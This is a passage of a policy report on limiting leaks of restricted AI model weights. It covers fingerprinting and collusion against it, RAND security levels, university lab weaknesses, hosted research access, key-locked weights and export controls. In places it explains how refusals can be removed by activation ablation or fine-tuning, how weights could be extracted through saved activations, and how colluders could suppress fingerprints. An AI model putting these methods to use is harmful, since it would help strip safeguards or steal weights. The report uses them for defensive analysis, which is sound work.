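Finally, Hagen argues that the number of keepers isn't the only factor, and that a secret lasts longer if they are professionals and each knows only part of it. Holders of weights can't divide the secret this way, since each needs the whole file.

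Grimes's lowest rate is almost certainly too low for weights that many people want. If 1,000 people had access to LLaMA, that rate, four leaks per million people per year, would put the chance of a leak in the first seven days below one in 10,000. LLaMA is famous because it leaked, so the rate can't be estimated from that case alone, but the chance is too small for bad luck to be a plausible explanation. Grimes also left out theft by outsiders, which a host has to include in its estimate. His work is better evidence that risk grows with the size of the group than it is for any particular level of risk.

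### Fingerprinted copies

A host might lower the leak rate by marking each holder's copy. After the LLaMA leak, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, compared this to the marked copies that film studios send critics before a release.

*EmbTracker* (2026), a paper on federated learning, in which several parties train a model together, notes that a watermark shared by every copy can prove which group a model came from but not which member leaked it. A host needs a watermark that identifies the recipient and survives changes to the model. *ZK-Trace* (2026) treats these as separate abilities, both distinct from proving ownership.

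The usual way to trace a leaked model is to train secret questions and answers into each holder's copy. The host then asks a suspect model the questions and checks whose answers it gives. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (Nasery, Hayase and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the questions look ordinary, so that someone running a stolen copy can't easily filter them out. To choose an answer, the method ranks the words the model might produce next, sets aside the most likely ones that together make up 80% of the probability, and picks at random from the next three, which makes the reply sensible but uncommon.

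This works even if the leaker offers the model through a website without sharing the file. But the host has to find the model first, and it can't send questions to a copy that a criminal group runs in private. The host also needs spare questions, because whoever runs the suspect model may notice the ones it uses and block them next time.

Adding fingerprints has become much easier. Nasery and colleagues added 24,576 of them to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters without a significant loss of ability, while earlier methods could add a few hundred at most. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to turn a written description, such as a secret phrase and a user's ID, into a small change to the weights, so the host doesn't need a new training run for each holder. In tests on models of up to 7 billion parameters, between 96% and 100% of the fingerprints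 worked. At the lower figure, 12 of the example model's 300 copies would lack a working fingerprint, so the host should test each copy before sending it.

Holders will often fine-tune their copies, and a useful fingerprint has to survive that. The results depend on the method.

| Work | What happened after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Nasery and colleagues | 77% of 1,024 fingerprints survived, compared with 9% for an older design trained in the same way |
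| Chen and colleagues | Most of the models tested kept their fingerprints |
| Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FPEdit* | 94% to 100% of fingerprints survived |
| *EverTracer* (2025) | An earlier method, HashChain, fell to nearly 0%, while the paper's own method stayed high |

A loss of 23% does little harm when there are a thousand fingerprints, since nearly 800 remain. When Chen and colleagues compressed the model by storing its weights at a quarter of their original precision, at least 94% of the fingerprints still worked. But most of these figures come from the inventors of the methods, who fine-tuned on general collections of instructions. A hobbyist might do that without meaning to remove a fingerprint, so these tests are milder than a determined attempt to erase one would be.

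Holders could also combine their copies. If two people with differently marked copies ask both copies the same question and get different answers, they have found a fingerprint and can suppress it. Nasery and colleagues counter this by giving each fingerprint to a random selection of copies, so that some fingerprints are common to all the conspirators' copies and stay hidden. Each marked answer adds a point to every copy that contains that fingerprint, and the copy with the highest score is the suspect. In a simulation with 2,048 copies and three conspirators, the method almost always identified one conspirator when each copy carried about 500 fingerprints, but it isn't guaranteed to identify the other two.

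The number of fingerprints needed rises very quickly with the number of conspirators but only slowly with the total number of holders. Nasery and colleagues think large conspiracies are unlikely because running several copies for every question is expensive. Someone who sells access to a stolen model would face that expense, but people who want to post the weights online can merge their copies once into a single file. *BlackCATT* (2026), another paper on federated learning, found that simple marks don't reliably survive when recipients average their copies, while marks designed for this attack do much better. Nasery and colleagues leave the combination of conspiracy and fine-tuning to future work.

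Fingerprinting can deter people who would leak on purpose and have something to lose, but even a perfect fingerprint can't prove who leaked a copy or bring it back. Suppose that half of all leaks are deliberate and that fingerprints prevent 80% of those. A leak rate of 0.1% then falls to 0.06%, and the example model's chance of leaking within six months falls from 14% to 9%. That reduction is worth the effort, but fingerprinting doesn't affect careless holders or outside thieves.

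Tracing also helps the holders who did not leak the weights. UK Biobank shut out every researcher when its records appeared for sale. A host that can trace a leak to one copy has less reason to suspect the other 299 holders and can keep working with them on the next model.

### Caps, cohorts and expiry

The simplest way to lower the risk is to approve fewer people. If the host will accept a 5% chance of a leak over six months, it can have about 1,000 holders if each has a 0.01% chance of leaking the file per year, 100 at 0.1%, or 10 at 1%. A cap on holders should count everyone who can reach the file, since otherwise a host could meet it by approving a few very large laboratories.

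A moderate cap on the number of holders can be a poor compromise. At a rate of 1%, cutting the number from 300 to 150 takes access away from 150 researchers and still leaves a 53% chance of a leak within six months. At 0.01%, the chance with all 300 is only 1.5%, so turning people away would reduce the risk very little. A host that fears the higher rate should approve a handful of people who can't do their work any other way, and offer the rest hosted access.

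Admitting holders in small groups reduces the risk without turning anyone away. The table uses a leak rate of 0.1% and assumes the example model's host approves 300 people in total over the six months.

| Schedule | Holder-years | Chance of a leak within six months |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 start at once and keep the weights | 150 | 14% |
| 50 start each month and keep the weights | 87.5 | 8% |
| 50 start each month and delete the weights after a month | 25 | 2.5% |
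| The same, but 47% never delete them | 54 | 5% |

The 47% is the share of UK Biobank's institutions that may have failed to confirm deletion. Even with that much neglect, expiry dates cut the risk of a leak by well over half compared with giving everyone the weights at once. The table assumes a forgotten copy is as likely to leak as one in use. The real risk could be higher because nobody is watching the copy, or lower because nobody is moving it around.

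Small groups also make an early leak less likely, and early leaks do the most damage because they end the restriction soonest. The chance of a leak in the first month is 0.4% with 50 holders and 2.5% with 300. But the host shouldn't add holders faster just because the first month passes without a leak. Fifty holders for one month is about four holder-years, and with no leaks in that time, the upper bound on the leak rate is still 72% per holder per year.

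A one-month term for everyone would be too short for many projects, and would push holders to ask for extensions or ignore the deadline. The host could instead base each holder's term on the planned work. Running one set of tests might get two weeks, and studying how fine-tuning changes the model might get three months.

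## Whether university labs can hold restricted weights securely

An expiry date shortens the time a holder must protect its copy from theft. A laboratory is secure enough if, while the restriction lasts, it would probably stop the people likely to want the file. For the example model, it would have to stop criminal groups and dishonest insiders for about six months. Intelligence agencies may want the model too, but very few organisations can keep them out.

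With 300 laboratories holding the weights, each has to be very reliable. If the host accepts a 5% chance that at least one of them leaks the weights within six months, each laboratory's chance of a leak can be at most 0.034% a year, or about one in 2,900.

### RAND's five security levels

The usual scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, listed 38 ways to steal weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SLs), each of which includes all the measures from the levels below it.

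| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, commercial security software |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of every copy, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Software that lets people use the weights but makes copying hard, approval by more than one person, two independent layers of defence |
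| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of the weights while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Protecting against a student who copies the weights onto a portable drive therefore requires SL3.

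The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND defines the first four levels by what a system can "likely" thwart, without giving a probability. Even a high probability may not be enough across 300 laboratories. If a criminal group attacked 20 of them, and each had a 95% chance of stopping it, there would be a 64% chance that at least one attack succeeded.

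SL3 is a sensible target for the example model because it covers threats from both criminal groups and insiders. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, also uses SL3 for models with strong cyber capability. A model meets that threshold if it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical expert eight hours. The template drops the security requirement for models weaker than an open-weight model that is already available. Under this rule, the example model's holders could stop maintaining SL3 once someone released a stronger open-weight model.

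Later work has mostly extended the scale. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), written with AI developers and government partners, lists specific controls for that level, some of them far from current practice. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) proposes five similar levels for research know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because someone can give it away in a short conversation.

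### What universities already have to meet

The standard American universities know best is NIST SP 800-171. It covers organisations outside government that hold controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but unclassified government information. It has 110 controls in 14 families. *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security*, a guide from Washington University in St. Louis, warns that putting these controls in place and maintaining them is slow and expensive.

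Medical researchers increasingly have to meet the same standard. NIH applied it to users of certain human genomic data from 25 January 2025, according to Penn's *NIH Data Management and Access Requirements for Sharing Genomic Data*. NIH (2025) then announced common security standards for its controlled-access repositories. Since 25 February 2026, anyone downloading data from the repositories it designates has had to meet SP 800-171 (USC Department of Contracts and Grants, *NIH Security Best Practices for Users of NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories*, 2026). NIH's policy is a close precedent for a model host, because NIH also sends sensitive files to universities. But its main safeguard at the application stage is that the researcher and the university both attest that they will use a compliant system.

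Universities doing military research may also have to comply with the Pentagon's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). According to COGR (2025), an association of research universities, Level 1 covers basic security, Level 2 follows SP 800-171, and Level 3 is for more sensitive data. Many institutions would have needed an outside assessor to certify them at Level 2 from November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that requirement in July, citing the cost to small businesses, and its chief information officer said there were too few assessors to meet the deadline (Department of War, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, 2026).

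The Pentagon still enforces the security standard through self-assessments and some government-led checks, according to Pillsbury's *DoD CMMC Phase II*. By late October a task force had suggested several changes, including a possible narrower restart of outside certification, but Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause* notes that none had been approved. Self-assessment is a weak substitute in the meantime. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that contractors doubt their own scores even though those scores are at a record high.

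US research security rules mainly address undisclosed foreign ties, so they do little to protect a file of model weights. According to Granted AI's guide for grant applicants, *NIH to Require Prior Approval for Domestic Subawards*, researchers must certify that they don't belong to malign foreign talent programmes, and training has been compulsory since 25 May 2026. A free one-hour module satisfies the training rule.

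None of these duties is enough to meet SL3. RAND lists SP 800-171 as one measure among several dozen at that level, so a university could meet all 110 controls and still let an approved user copy the weights in one go. RAND also expects SL3 systems to meet CMMC Level 3 eventually. A private company's model is neither government information nor NIH data, so the host has to write any standard into its own contract. The contract should specify which revision of SP 800-171 applies (the Pentagon enforces Revision 2, although Revision 3 exists) and allow an equivalent standard for universities outside the United States.

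### How universities cope

The largest research universities can probably comply, but many others can't. *CIO Perspectives on Research Data Security and CMMC Compliance* (Perlowski, 2025) summarises a November 2025 webinar in which four university chief information officers discussed CMMC. One expected the largest institutions to manage but called compliance "nearly impossible" for many others, which lack the security and infrastructure staff. That is one official's opinion, but it is consistent with the plans of Washington State University (WSU), a sizeable public institution. According to WSU's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)*, the university planned to have Level 2 systems available by November 2026 and wasn't pursuing Level 3.

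The Pentagon estimated in its 2024 rule that an outside Level 2 certification would cost a larger organisation about $118,000 over three years, not counting the security measures. If each of the example model's 300 holders needed its own certification, the total would be about $35 million, while checking the identities of all 10,000 applicants might cost $72,000. A university that already has a certified system could spread the cost over many projects.

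Universities complain most about paperwork. EDUCAUSE, an association for university technology staff, told the Pentagon that managing and documenting compliance often costs more than the security measures themselves (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*). EDUCAUSE was arguing for lighter rules, so it had reason to stress this. Hive Systems reports that other respondents also pointed to the cost of software licences and specialised systems. Ending outside audits therefore wouldn't make good security cheap, and Cummings accepts that universities would still have to pay for the security measures.

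Self-assessment also carries a legal risk, because the US government can recover money under the False Claims Act from contractors who misstate their compliance. Penn State agreed in 2024 to pay $1.25 million to settle claims about 15 contracts, and Georgia Tech's research corporation agreed in 2025 to pay $875,000. In the Georgia Tech case, the Justice Department alleged that a laboratory doing cyber-defence research had not run antivirus software, and that the university had reported a score of 98 out of 110 that didn't describe any system used for the work. Neither settlement established liability. If the allegations are true, the kind of laboratory that would ask for the example model did not meet even SL1.

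In 2020 criminals encrypted servers at the University of California, San Francisco's medical school, and the university paid them about $1.14 million. SL2 and SL3 are supposed to stop this kind of attacker, though one case can't show how often they get into academic systems.

### One laboratory with the weights

Suppose a 20-person lab gets the example model for three months to study how fine-tuning removes its refusals. The lab has a small server room, a share of the university's computing cluster, and no security staff. If the model is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, its weights take up about 810 gigabytes.

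On the first day, a postdoc could download the file to an office computer, move it to the server and forget to delete the original. The laboratory would then no longer meet SL2, which requires weights to stay on servers. AI developers have a similar problem. In *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker notes that their weights sometimes still sit on researchers' laptops. The host could keep the postdoc from leaving a copy on the office computer by sending the file only to a named server.

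The laboratory can't run a model this big on its own machines, so it copies the weights to the shared cluster. The cluster's administrators can now read the file, and one wrong permission setting would open it to every other user. Some of RAND's experts wanted at most a few dozen people to have access to a model's weights, and the laboratory already accounts for 20. A well-run cluster might still meet SL2, but it would fail SL3, which requires dedicated machines for the weights and an interface that makes them hard to copy.

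University networks also make theft quick, because they are built to move large research datasets. At 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy the whole file in about 11 minutes. A hardware limit of 10 megabits per second, the kind of measure RAND places at SL4, would stretch that to seven and a half days and give somebody time to notice. It would also make the connection useless for most other research.

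Once experiments begin, the number of copies grows. Ten fully fine-tuned versions that don't refuse requests would take up more than eight terabytes. A student facing a long queue for the cluster might rent processors from a cloud company and upload a version there. In the Penn State case, the government alleged, among other things, that the university used a cloud provider that didn't meet the Pentagon's requirements. SL2 requires the laboratory to keep track of every copy on its network, which is difficult when students name the files themselves. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can defeat an otherwise thorough defence.

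Attackers can also get in through home computers. RAND describes how the breach of LastPass, a password storage company, began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update. A student who logs in to the cluster from an old laptop creates the same risk, so SL2 includes strict rules on remote work.

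People also leave during the project. If a quarter of each laboratory's members leave every year, the 300 laboratories will see about 750 departures in six months. If universities fail to close 2% of those accounts, 15 former members will still be able to log in. Closing accounts promptly doesn't help if a student has already taken a copy of the weights, or if members share passwords, as researchers with access to UK Biobank reportedly did.

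After three months the professor deletes the main file and signs the statement. Copies may remain on the office computer, in the cloud account, in the fine-tuned versions and in the university's automatic backups. Encryption would help, because destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including the backups. But any copies that someone decrypted and saved elsewhere would still be readable.

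### Whether openness and security conflict

Cummings describes why standard security rules fit universities badly. Military research often takes place in fairly open buildings where other people teach and study, and projects cross departments, institutions and countries. SL3 requires limiting access to a few closely monitored people on machines used for nothing else, but doctoral students need to discuss and publish their work, and other researchers can't fully check the results without access to the same model.

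A university could hold restricted weights in a secure facility without securing its whole campus. MIT does its classified research at Lincoln Laboratory, on an Air Force base, and keeps its main campus open. Many of the research data centres that hold confidential US government statistics are at universities. Researchers who work in such a place can still publish their findings, because a paper on how fine-tuning removed a model's refusals doesn't need to include the weights.

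The reply shows that a university can run a secure facility, but not that an ordinary laboratory could do the same, because Lincoln Laboratory has its own staff, buildings and funding. A room built for statistical tables may also lack the processors to run a large model. The officers in Perlowski's webinar wanted a shared cloud system that meets CMMC, so that smaller universities wouldn't each have to build their own. That would help with cost, but a thief who broke in could reach several universities' copies of the weights at once.

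### Which level each kind of institution can reach

RAND doesn't rate universities or national laboratories, so these are estimates based on its lists of measures and on the evidence above.

| Institution | Level it can plausibly reach | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary university laboratory | SL1, or SL2 if the university's central staff run the servers | Stray copies, shared administrators, people leaving |
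| Well-funded secure centre | SL2 reliably, and SL3 with dedicated machines and security staff | Cost, and stopping approved users from copying the file |
| National laboratory | SL3, and perhaps SL4 on an isolated system | Protecting the weights while researchers use the model |

National laboratories that do classified work already have guards, vetted staff and isolated networks. These give them a big advantage but don't guarantee security. RAND points out that several US intelligence agencies have suffered severe breaches. None of the three can reach SL5 unless the new standard leads to equipment that nobody could buy in 2024.

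A host that insists on SL3 for the example model will therefore have to turn away most of its 300 holders. Suppose 20 secure centres remain. If each ordinary laboratory has a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, cutting the number of holders from 300 to 20 lowers the chance of a leak within six months from 78% to about 10%. If the centres' better security also cuts the annual rate to 0.1%, the chance falls to 1%. Both rates are assumptions. The other 280 applicants would have to study the model on machines that somebody else secures.

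## Giving researchers inside access without a copy

Many researchers who can't secure a model's weights themselves need white-box access, the ability to inspect or change the model's internals, which an ordinary API doesn't provide. For example, researchers discovered that removing a single pattern from a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, can switch off its refusals. Thinking Machines points out that they could discover this only because they had open weights to study.

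A host can offer this kind of access in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the researcher can do | What stays hidden from the researcher | Who can watch the work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote experiments | Read and change activations, compute gradients, run training loops | The weights file, if the host limits downloads | The host | Shared machines, sometimes free to researchers |
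| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model on their own data | The weights file and most of the internals | The host | A fee for each unit of training text |
| Secure research room | Almost anything, inside the room | Nothing, but the file can't leave | The room's operator | Separate hardware for each project |
| Confidential computing | Run a program that both sides have approved | The weights | Nobody, apart from the agreed results | Secure processors, and time to agree on the program |

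### Remote experiments

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, runs large open-weight models for researchers. NDIF's *Get Started* describes the service as free. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works. A researcher writes an experiment in Python, and a tool called NNsight turns it into a graph of operations and sends the graph to the server. The server carries out those operations between the steps of the model's own calculation and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. In one example, a few lines of code set three neurons in a small Llama model to a fixed value, which made the model complete a sentence with "lie" instead of "truth".

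The server accepts a description of an experiment instead of an arbitrary program, so many users can safely share one loaded model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, runs arbitrary code and needs a separate copy of the model for each user. Sharing matters because few academics can run the largest models themselves. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed 184 papers on model internals. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored under 40% on a standard knowledge test, although much stronger open models existed.

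NDIF hosts only open-weight models, so it has never had to keep weights secret. A service that hosts restricted weights would have to stop researchers from extracting them through their results. Much of a layer's computation is multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, y = Wx, so a researcher who can choose x and save y can work out W one column at a time. But the saved results would take up about as much space as the weights. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) therefore suggests limiting outgoing data so tightly that stealing the weights would take all users' combined bandwidth for months or years.

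Suppose the example model takes up 810 gigabytes. To prevent the 300 researchers from jointly extracting it within six months, the host would have to limit each of them to 15 megabytes of downloads a day, or under 4 if a copy compressed to a quarter of its size would be good enough for them. In a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, 4 megabytes holds about 120 snapshots of one layer's activations. That's very little for research that needs millions of snapshots, unless the researcher analyses them on the server and downloads a summary.

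A cap on outgoing data won't stop a researcher from taking out a working cyberattack, and anyone who can change the model's activations can probably switch off its refusals. The host would therefore also have to monitor what the model writes.

### Hosted fine-tuning

Thinking Machines' *Tinker* is a service for training models on the company's machines. The researcher supplies the data and the loss function, which measures the model's error, and runs the training loop from an ordinary computer. Tinker supports models from 1 billion to over 1 trillion parameters. It offers only low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights.

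LoRA would suit an organization that hosts restricted weights, because the additional weights it trains do nothing without the original model, so the researcher could download them. Tinker currently offers this for open-weight models. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) bar customers from downloading the company's own models unless it agrees in writing. They also let its staff review customers' activity and suspend customers without notice. Partly for that reason, the company considers hosted fine-tuning safer than publishing weights, though riskier than an ordinary API.

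Small experiments are cheap. According to Beam (2026), a cloud company, training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Tinker has cost $0.44 per million tokens (word fragments) since July. Training once on 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each would cost $11, and larger models cost more.

A researcher could use such a service to study how fine-tuning removes the example model's refusals. But if the experiment worked, the researcher would have access to a hacking model that refuses nothing. The host could avoid this by running the cyber tests itself and returning only the scores.

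### Secure rooms for models

A secure room for models would work like the remote rooms that hold medical and statistical data. The nearest large example is Meta's Researcher Platform, where approved researchers analyse the company's data. Meta's *Download machine learning models* explains that researchers can bring in models from an approved list on Hugging Face. They must request a review to use any other model, and Meta considers only text models with an open-source licence. Once Meta approves a model, every researcher on the platform can use it. These models are already public, so the platform is a precedent for controlling what enters a room but provides no evidence on whether a room can stop weights from leaving.

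A room that held the example model would give researchers the most freedom, because they could run their own software directly on the weights. If each project needs its own $200,000 machine, as it would with a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, 20 simultaneous projects would need $4 million of hardware. The operator would also have to limit each project's total exports, since someone who can run any program can split the weights into small, innocent-looking files.

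### Confidential computing

Confidential computing uses processors with a sealed area, called an enclave, that even the machine's owner can't read. The hardware issues a signed statement of which program is running there, which the developer and an evaluator can check before sending anything. The developer can then load its weights and the evaluator can load secret test questions, and only the results they agreed to release come out.

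OpenMined, a non-profit, has tested this kind of access with AI developers. Its *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes a small pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute that used an open model in place of Anthropic's own. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test with a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, never saw the weights, and Google DeepMind never saw their prompts or the model's responses.

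In those tests the evaluators sent prompts and didn't examine the model's internals. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes a design from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would give an auditor more access. The auditor could record activations and steer the model, with controls on what leaves the enclave.

Hiding prompts from the developer is valuable in an audit, but with a dangerous model like the example, it also means nobody will notice a researcher asking for attacks. The developer and the researcher can agree on a program that returns only scores, but a researcher who is still exploring doesn't know in advance what to compute. Enclaves therefore suit fixed tests better than open-ended research.

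### Which research these services could support

The best evidence on what researchers do with weights is *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It analysed 258 papers from 2019 to 2024 (242 without duplicates) that used open models in ways that required the weights. It compared open weights mainly with OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service, so the last column here is an estimate based on the four arrangements above. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers used the models in several ways.

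| Kind of research | Share of papers | Could a hosted service support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Mostly, with a service like Tinker |
| Examining internals | 27% | Mostly, with remote experiments |
| Compressing a model | 27% | In a secure room, but the researcher couldn't publish the smaller model |
| Other modifications | 16% | Temporary changes remotely, the rest in a secure room |
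| Continued pretraining on large datasets | 8% | In a secure room with a lot of computing power |
| Combining models | 8% | In a secure room |
| Testing hardware | 1% | Only on the host's own machines |

Hosted services are best suited to some of the most common research tasks, such as training a model on new data. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 did this, and Tinker was built for it. OpenAI's service couldn't have supported most of them, because it capped uploads at 512 megabytes, offered only three preset methods, and showed researchers little besides error and accuracy figures. Tinker removes some of those limits, but it offers only one training method, LoRA, so it is little use to researchers inventing new ones. They couldn't have used it to develop prefix-tuning, for example, which is a way to adapt a model with fewer resources. One of the papers introduced that method,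 and later papers have cited it more than 4,000 times.

Miller and colleagues included only papers that needed weights, so their figures don't show how much of AI research needs them. The papers also used models that anyone could download. The mix of research would probably be different for a restricted model, because someone who wants to shrink a model to fit on a phone can practise on an open one. The questions that require the example model itself are mostly about how it finds flaws and how easily its safeguards can be removed, and researchers can study both through remote experiments and hosted fine-tuning. A host that offered those two services could probably satisfy most of its legitimate applicants and keep a secure room for the rest.

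### Locking abilities inside public weights

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Tiered Language Model, which has published weights but keeps some abilities locked. The secret key lists pairs of components in different layers for the user to swap. The swaps involve about 5% of the weights. The published file runs as an ordinary model without the key, and making the swaps rearranges the same weights into a model that can do more.

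The developer has to train for this from the start, because swapping parts of a finished model would wreck it. In the first stage, both arrangements learn from public data. The swappable weights, S, learn only from the keyed model's errors, while the other weights learn from both models' errors, so the public model learns not to depend much on S. In the second stage, the developer freezes the other weights and trains S on the private data to minimise

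L(S) = L_private(S) + β · D(S)

where L_private is the keyed model's error on the private data, D is how far the public model's predictions have drifted from what they were before this stage (measured as a KL divergence), and β sets how much that drift counts.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. The larger one learned Spanish in its keyed form, while its public form didn't improve at Spanish. The smaller one memorised 400 invented biographies and recalled all of them with the key and none without it. In another test, three keys unlocked German, Turkish and Spanish in turn, and each higher tier kept the abilities of those below it. The scheme can add as little as 5% to the computing needed for initial training.

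Attacks on the lock also failed. Training the public model on half the biographies revealed nothing about the other half, and a partial key was nearly useless unless an attacker had more than 90% of it. The weights do partly reveal which components can be swapped, but not how to swap them.

These results are encouraging for a first attempt, but the models were tiny, the locked abilities were harmless, and El Feghali and colleagues offer no proof that the lock is secure. The biography test is also easier for the lock to pass than a hacking test would be, because nobody can work out one invented person's salary from another's. An attacker with examples of software exploits, however, could train the public model to write new ones without breaking the lock. The public model would presumably also keep its ordinary programming ability, which overlaps heavily with hacking.

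A leaked key is as irreversible as leaked weights, because everybody already has the file it unlocks and the developer can't change the key for downloaded copies. The key would also be much easier to steal because it is so small, about 266 kilobytes for a model with 100 billion parameters. At 10 megabits per second, a thief would need almost two days to copy that model's weights but only a fifth of a second to copy the key. Giving the key to 300 researchers therefore carries at least as much leak risk as giving them restricted weights, and since they would all have the same key, a leaked one wouldn't identify the leaker. The developer could instead keep the key on a server. The public could still download the model, but its restricted abilities would be available only through hosted access.

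### Who controls the research

The main objection to hosted access is that the developer controls research on its own product. The developer can choose which experiments to allow, watch them as they run, and withdraw the model before a critic finishes.

Some existing terms support the objection. Thinking Machines offers safety researchers grants of up to $50,000 in Tinker credits. In its *Safety Research Grant Program Terms & Conditions* (2026), the company encourages them to publish, but requires anyone whose work uses its materials or mentions the company to send it a copy and get written approval first. Since the grant pays for the company's own service, this probably covers almost every resulting paper. There is no public evidence that Thinking Machines has blocked one, but a researcher who found something embarrassing would need its permission to publish.

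Services also change while people are using them. OpenAI revised its fine-tuning service twice during the CSET study and halved the amount of data a user could upload. Beam reports that Tinker retired all its launch models after about eight months, much less time than a doctorate takes. Researchers who lose access to a hosted open model can download it and continue their work, but they couldn't do that with the example model.

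*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't fully trust an evaluation if the evaluators had no privacy from the model's owner. An owner that sees the test questions could train its next model to pass them. But someone has to watch for misuse of a dangerous model, so it's better for a party other than the developer to do the monitoring.

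Bau proposes neutral hosts, with the National Science Foundation's service as the first. A neutral host would need a copy of the weights, but that adds far less risk than 300 copies would. If each person with access has a 0.1% chance of leaking the weights in a year, a centre with 20 staff has a 1% chance of a leak in six months, compared with 14% for 300 individual holders. The developer would still have to agree to hand over the model, and could set conditions. The agreement should let the host approve experiments without consulting the developer, and should guarantee that each version of the model stays available until the projects that depend on it have finished.

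## Screening downloads by country and sanctions list

Even a neutral host with the only copy of a model outside its developer has to decide which countries' researchers it may serve. This decision is partly legal, because sanctions and export controls can apply to weights. Restricting access to make a model safer can also bring it under rules that would not apply to a public download.

### What the law requires

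US law matters most here, since Hugging Face, Kaggle and many of the developers who use them are American. Sanctions forbid dealings with people and companies on a list published by the Treasury Department, and wider embargoes cover Cuba, Iran, North Korea and several Russian-occupied regions of Ukraine. These rules apply even when the product is free, and the Treasury can fine a company that didn't know whom it was serving. Books, films and other "informational materials" are largely exempt, but it is unsettled whether model weights qualify.

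Export controls are federal rules on moving goods, services, technology and information across borders, and Cremean (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act as the central statute. An exporter first determines an item's category, then checks whether that category needs a licence for the country, the recipient and the intended use. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations, and exporters may need a licence to supply them even with ordinary items. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as a "deemed export", so a professor may need a licence to share a file with a foreign student at the same university.

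The export rules don't cover most published material. Software or technology counts as published once it is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting a file on an open website normally qualifies. Hosting tiers differ in how well they fit that definition.

| Tier | Does it count as published? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Yes | Anyone can take the file and pass it on |
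| Click-through | Probably, if the licence allows sharing | Everyone who asks gets the file, though they must accept terms first |
| Identity-verified | Doubtful | The host turns some people away |
| Vetted-researcher | No | The host picks the recipients and forbids them to share |

No court seems to have ruled on gated weights, so the two middle rows are a reading of the definition, not settled law. On that reading, a host that carefully restricts access may have to do more checks than one that publishes openly. If the host of the example model publishes the weights, it needs no export licence for anyone. If it restricts them to 300 vetted holders, it may have to ask about the citizenship of everyone who can open the file, which means 6,000 people if each holder is a laboratory of 20.

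Weights that lose the exclusion don't always need a licence. Unless a rule names weights specifically, they probably fall into a residual category that exporters can send to most countries without a licence, though not to embargoed places, many listed organisations or weapons programmes. But the Commerce Department can write to a single company and require a licence for a particular item, as it did with Anthropic in June 2026.

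### From the January 2025 rule to the June 2026 directive

The Biden administration first tried to control weights themselves in its Framework for AI Diffusion, published in January 2025. The framework created an export category, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that the rule excluded models whose weights are public. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* attributes the exclusion partly to the backlash against a California bill that had covered open models. A gated model would have fit awkwardly under the rule, since it is neither closed in the usual sense nor published.

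The rule never took full effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it.

Thirteen months later the Commerce Department went much further with Anthropic. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, the company received a directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The directive imposed a licence requirement, and Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The company switched off both models for everybody that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026).

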